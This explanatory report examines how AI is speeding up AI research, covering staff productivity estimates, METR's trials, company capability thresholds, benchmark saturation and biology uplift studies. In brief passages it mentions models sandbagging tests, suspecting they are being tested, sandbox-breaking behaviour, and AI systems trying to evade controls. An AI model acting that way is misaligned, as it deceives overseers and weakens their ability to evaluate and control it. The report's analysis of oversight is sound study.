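Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect than any of these measures show. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the figure staff had given a few months earlier for Mythos 5. Many of the answers came from informal polls on Slack. METR considers them very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into answering and partly because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

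The staff may have meant different things by "productive". When Anthropic asked 16 employees about Opus 4.6, their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* therefore recommends surveying people who understand exactly how the possible definitions differ. METR had complained in May that an earlier staff survey at Anthropic was too small and its questions too coarse to give much evidence about risk.

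In METR's survey of technical workers, also from May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. AI makes it easy to do things that were not worth doing before. Someone who has an agent draw a chart in five minutes may count the five hours it would have taken by hand as time saved, even though they would never have spent that long on it.

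Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Kwa (2026) argues that standard economic models still imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, provided that each line is worth as much as before. In a simple model where coding makes up a third of the work and output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the gain is smaller if agents write longer or less useful code.

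METR's randomised trials provide the best reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. In 2025, 16 experienced developers listed tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* recounts that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. With AI they took 19% longer, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

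The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown result is out of date. In a follow-up, METR found signs that newer tools speed developers up, but the trial had become unreliable. A randomised trial needs people who will do some of their tasks without AI, and many developers no longer wanted to. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR explaining that it was also hard to measure the time spent on a task when a developer had several agents working at once.

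Some developers also kept tasks out of the follow-up because they did not want to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, according to METR. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI might save one hour on each of five tasks and eight hours on each of the others. If the developer entered only the first five, the trial would measure a saving of 10%, but AI would save 45% across all ten. The follow-up therefore probably understated the benefit of AI, whereas people's own estimates in the first trial had overstated it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, which developers may be more willing to complete.

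### What a doubling implies about taste

Cotra thinks a figure close to the employees' estimate may be right after all. Cotra reasons that a model's capability depends on both better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to provide half of the growth and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model that gives them equal weight, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and arrives at very roughly ten times as much labour, equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast.

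This agrees well with the employees' 12, but only if the supply of computing for experiments has grown no faster than usual, which Tadepalli disputes. In the same simple model, doubling that supply would cut the necessary gain in labour from nine times to 4.5 times.

Either figure would mean that AI helps with much more than typing code. By Amdahl's law, a researcher can become ten times as fast only if the work that AI does not speed up took less than a tenth of the original time. For a gain of 4.5 times, that work must have taken less than about 22%. If choosing and interpreting experiments used to take half of a researcher's day, AI would have to be speeding up those parts too, or replacing some of the judgement with extra tests.

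But people could still be supplying all the judgement if it takes up little of their day, as Owen's interviews suggested. Suppose judgement takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI makes everything else 19 times as fast. The researcher then works ten times as fast overall, even if AI doesn't help decide what to try. Each human decision just directs far more work. This would fit what employees told METR about AI mostly assisting people. The doubling at Anthropic is therefore not good evidence that models have acquired a researcher's judgement.

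A second doubling of the pace of algorithmic progress would be more informative. In Cotra's simple model, it would take four times as much labour as the first, or 40 times the original amount, without extra computing for experiments. In this example, a researcher who still makes all the decisions can never become more than 20 times as fast, so AI would have to take over some of the judgement, or the company would have to find a way of doing research that needs less of it.

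## Can coding and maths scores tell whether a model's research ability is dangerous?

AI companies have to decide how to respond to faster research before anyone knows how much judgement their models have. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published safety rules with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. All three have thresholds for AI research, and none defines a threshold by a coding or maths score.

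### What counts as dangerous

Under the July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts "dramatic acceleration", meaning that it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate. The normal rate is the faster of the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the best rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research, and not just more staff or computing, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

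Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a combined factor of 9. A year at double the rate would therefore bring a factor of 9 × 9, or 81.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development. The table compares the Critical level with Anthropic's threshold and with the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

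| Company | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Twice the normal rate |
| OpenAI | A superhuman AI research scientist | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost | Substantially faster than in the past |

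METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which puts the company close to its own threshold, but a similar speedup at OpenAI would be far from OpenAI's Critical threshold. Some of the thresholds' wording is also vague. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises OpenAI for not explaining how a superhuman research scientist would differ from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

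### From test scores to staff opinion

Companies first used automated tests to show what models could not do. In 2025, Anthropic had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. A model that failed at short research engineering tasks clearly could not do that, so a low score was enough to show that it was below the threshold.

This stopped working once models passed the tests, as they did with the training-speed test that Clark cites. In the system card for Opus 4.6, its February 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had saturated most of the automated tests and that these tests no longer helped to rule out dangerous autonomy. Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools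 around it.

This survey is weak evidence because it covered only sixteen people, who were judging a product their employer wanted to release. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's broader case from the same month did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. By August, Anthropic still rated the risk as low but was less confident because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

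Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Mythos 5.1 bases its low rating on two comparisons. The model was well below the ability of the company's own researchers and engineers, and its effect on the speed of research was "in line with current trends". The second comparison is not very reassuring if the trend has become steeper, because a model could fit a trend twice as steep as the old one and still be a reason for concern. The main public estimate of the trend also comes from an index of benchmark scores, so benchmarks still influence the decision indirectly.

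OpenAI has relied more on automated tests. In 2025, it had GPT-5 reproduce code changes its staff had made, enter machine-learning competitions and replicate research papers. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only risk category for which OpenAI named no outside evaluator in the system card for the later GPT-5.5. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", test results meant to give warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. Its tests have included RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR.

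### Has Anthropic reached its own threshold?

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, 2026, states that the model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock market listing to say that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the two statements are compatible because the card is about one model, while the prospectus is based on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

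Anthropic had moved towards this position in stages. Its August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. The first version of its prospectus, on October 26, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, Anthropic added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. At that point it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, as UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports.

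Others thought the company was late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. Cotra compared METR's main assessment with the wording of the policy and concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to the card's finding for the same reason, since METR had just published its estimate.

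The public evidence comes close to meeting the policy's conditions. A doubling is well within the interval around METR's estimate of 1.9. METR and Tadepalli disagree about whether AI caused most of the acceleration or less than half, but the policy requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be *plausible*, and even a share somewhat below half could qualify. The Indian Express reports that METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

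Whether someone thinks the threshold has been met therefore depends partly on how much weight they give forecasts. Benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them, so a company that waits for a clear doubling will act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast about unreleased models, and Anthropic has not said which models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

### What a high or low score is worth

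None of these documents relies on a coding score alone, and a simple case shows why. Suppose a model must be good at coding to automate research, but also needs other abilities, such as research taste. Then a model with a low coding score is safe in this respect, but one with a high score may or may not be dangerous, depending on whether it has the other abilities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untested model has a 10% chance of being able to automate research. Every model that can do so gets a high coding score, but so do 60% of those that can't. Out of 1,000 untested models, 100 are dangerous and score high, and 540 of the other 900 also score high. A high score therefore raises the chance of danger only from 10% to about 16% (100/640), while a low score reduces it to zero.

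A high score was stronger evidence of danger when fewer models could get one. If only 5% of harmless models could, a high score would raise the chance of danger from 10% to 69% (100/145). If every model gets a high score, the chance stays at 10%. Once the tests are saturated, few new models score low enough to be clearly safe, and a high score no longer helps distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

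This reasoning assumes that every dangerous model scores high and that coding skill is not enough for dangerous research, but either assumption can be wrong.

A dangerous model may score low because the test does not draw out its full ability. Faulty grading hid much of what models could do in SciCode, and a token limit restricted Opus 5's performance in TCS-Bench. A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Such suspicion is not evidence of sandbagging, but Anthropic says it makes behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

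If the test in the invented example gave a low score to one in five dangerous models, 20 of the 380 low-scoring models would be dangerous. That risk, about 5%, may be too high to ignore.

A benchmark that allows only one attempt can also understate a model's ability. A model that solves a research programming problem in 2% of its attempts would look weak. But if a program can check the answers and the attempts are independent, a company that pays for 100 attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one correct solution (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Evaluators can reduce this error by giving the model as many attempts as a company could afford.

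Search also makes coding skill more dangerous on its own, because a model can use testing in place of some of the judgement, as Karpathy's agent did. For AI research that can be scored quickly and reliably, such as making a program run faster, a high coding score is therefore stronger evidence of danger than the invented example suggests. It remains weaker evidence for open-ended projects like those in the shadow evaluations.

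People can also supply the missing judgement. A model that can't tell a promising experiment from a pointless one may be harmless on its own, but it can help a company full of good researchers get much more out of each decision they make. It could speed up research dramatically without being able to replace anyone. Anthropic's policy allows for this by counting either dramatic acceleration or the ability to replace researchers. But a test that leaves an agent alone with a problem measures little of what the agent can do for a skilled team, so failing it is no evidence that the company's research won't speed up.

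### False alarms and missed dangers

Even people who agree on the chance of danger can disagree about when to act. If acting needlessly costs *C* and failing to act in time costs *M*, acting has the lower expected cost when the chance of danger is above

*C* / (*C* + *M*)

Someone who thinks a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should act when the chance of danger is above 2%, while someone who thinks it is four times as bad should wait until the chance is above 20%. In the invented example, the chance is 16% after a high score, so the first person would act and the second would not, even though they agree on the evidence. With the imperfect test, the first person would act even after a low score. This assumes that acting in time would prevent the harm, which nobody can guarantee.

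False alarms hurt AI companies. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI also says that pausing training of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories followed similar standards. Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone could even make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. On this view, a false alarm could reduce safety as well as revenue. The argument may be right, but it also suits a company that would rather not pause.

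Cotra has reasons for a lower bar. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, so an alarm six months late would use up half the time available. Some of the harm might also be irreversible. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may lose sight of parts of its own research process, and that would make it harder for the company to correct its mistake later.

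The downside of an alarm also depends on what developers do in response. Anthropic's plans at this threshold include keeping records of all critical AI development work, using AI to search them for signs of trouble, and starting ambitious security projects. These measures make sense even if the threshold turns out to be some way off. The policy's more demanding recommendations apply to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own. Better record-keeping is justified even if an early warning has a fairly low probability of being right, but stopping a company's research requires stronger evidence.

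OpenAI said it treated a model as potentially Critical in hacking because it could not rule out that level of ability. The same low bar for AI research would require a company to act unless it could show that its models fall short of the Critical level, and it cannot show that with saturated tests.

### Written biology and work at the bench

Biology has a better record of comparing test scores with what people can do in practice. Models do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which covers practical problems that arise in experiments, OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, while specialists averaged 22% on questions from their own areas.

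Language models also raise the scores of people without training. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on biology tasks done at a computer as novices with only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a study of hands-on laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resembled a virology project. The researchers, who had published their analysis plan in advance, randomly gave 77 participants access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

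| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the main sequence of tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In an analysis that combined the tasks, models made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with access to models also tended to get further through tasks they did not finish.

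So few people completed the sequence that a trial of this size would have missed even a tripling of the success rate at least a third of the time. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. The result does show that models can give excellent written answers without making novices competent in the laboratory, and that a fourfold gain at a computer is a poor predictor of the gain in laboratory work.

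Part of the gap between test scores and laboratory performance comes from physical skill, which AI research hardly requires. An agent can write and run a machine-learning experiment without needing a novice to carry it out. Test scores should therefore predict performance better in AI research than in laboratory work, although both require interpreting unexpected results.

A later exercise with experts involved no bench work and still found the model's judgement weak. Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2 to work on two difficult scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. In passages of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, 27 of 32 participants thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.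 But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

Despite such weaknesses, Anthropic applies a low bar to known weapons. It judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make one, so it restricts the public version. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards on Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, block most biology research, so scientists with legitimate projects have to apply for special access. Anthropic would evidently rather inconvenience many biologists than help one attacker. It judges that its models still fall short for weapons that would take rare expertise to develop. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants Anthropic to say in advance what result would change the decision.

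### What could replace the scores

OpenAI has proposed limits based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, and lower is better. A regulator or an industry body could require extra safeguards once a model's perplexity falls below an agreed value. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values on its own private code, so nobody else can verify them. Perplexity also measures a model's general ability and doesn't show who chooses the experiments.

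Another option is to monitor how the research is done. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as computing, instead of people. If researchers spent less and less time choosing experiments while progress stayed fast, AI would probably be making more of the choices. Any one of these measures can mislead. For example, the share spent on capital would also rise if processors became more expensive. Chan and colleagues recommend reading several measures together for this reason.

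They also want to know whether people can still oversee the work. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Companies could record which high-stakes decisions rely on AI, what their AI systems are allowed to do, and how often those systems try to evade controls. They could also recheck old AI-produced work and count the errors that reviewers missed. If AI were making more of the important decisions while these errors became more common, that would be a reason to worry, whatever the models scored on coding tests.

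Much of this information is commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report showed. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the figures confidentially and publish only industry-wide totals. Outside groups can estimate staff numbers and computing use from public sources, and could build software to track researchers' time.

OpenAI now requires a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough, in addition to its tests. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. A safety case can include evidence that no benchmark captures, but someone outside the company has to be able to challenge it.

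Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues advocate open-world evaluations, which test the missing abilities more directly. An agent gets a long, messy task in a realistic setting, and people study both the result and the record of what the agent did. This method showed why the agents in the shadow evaluations failed, which a score alone could not have shown. But reading the long logs is slow, and Anthropic's models now change every few weeks.

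A company could learn more from such evaluations by running each project three ways: with an agent alone, with an agent that an experienced researcher directs for an hour a day, and with the researcher alone. If the directed agent did far better than the other two, the model would be speeding up research while people still supplied the judgement. If the agent alone did as well as the directed one, the company could no longer rely on poor judgement to limit what its models can do.
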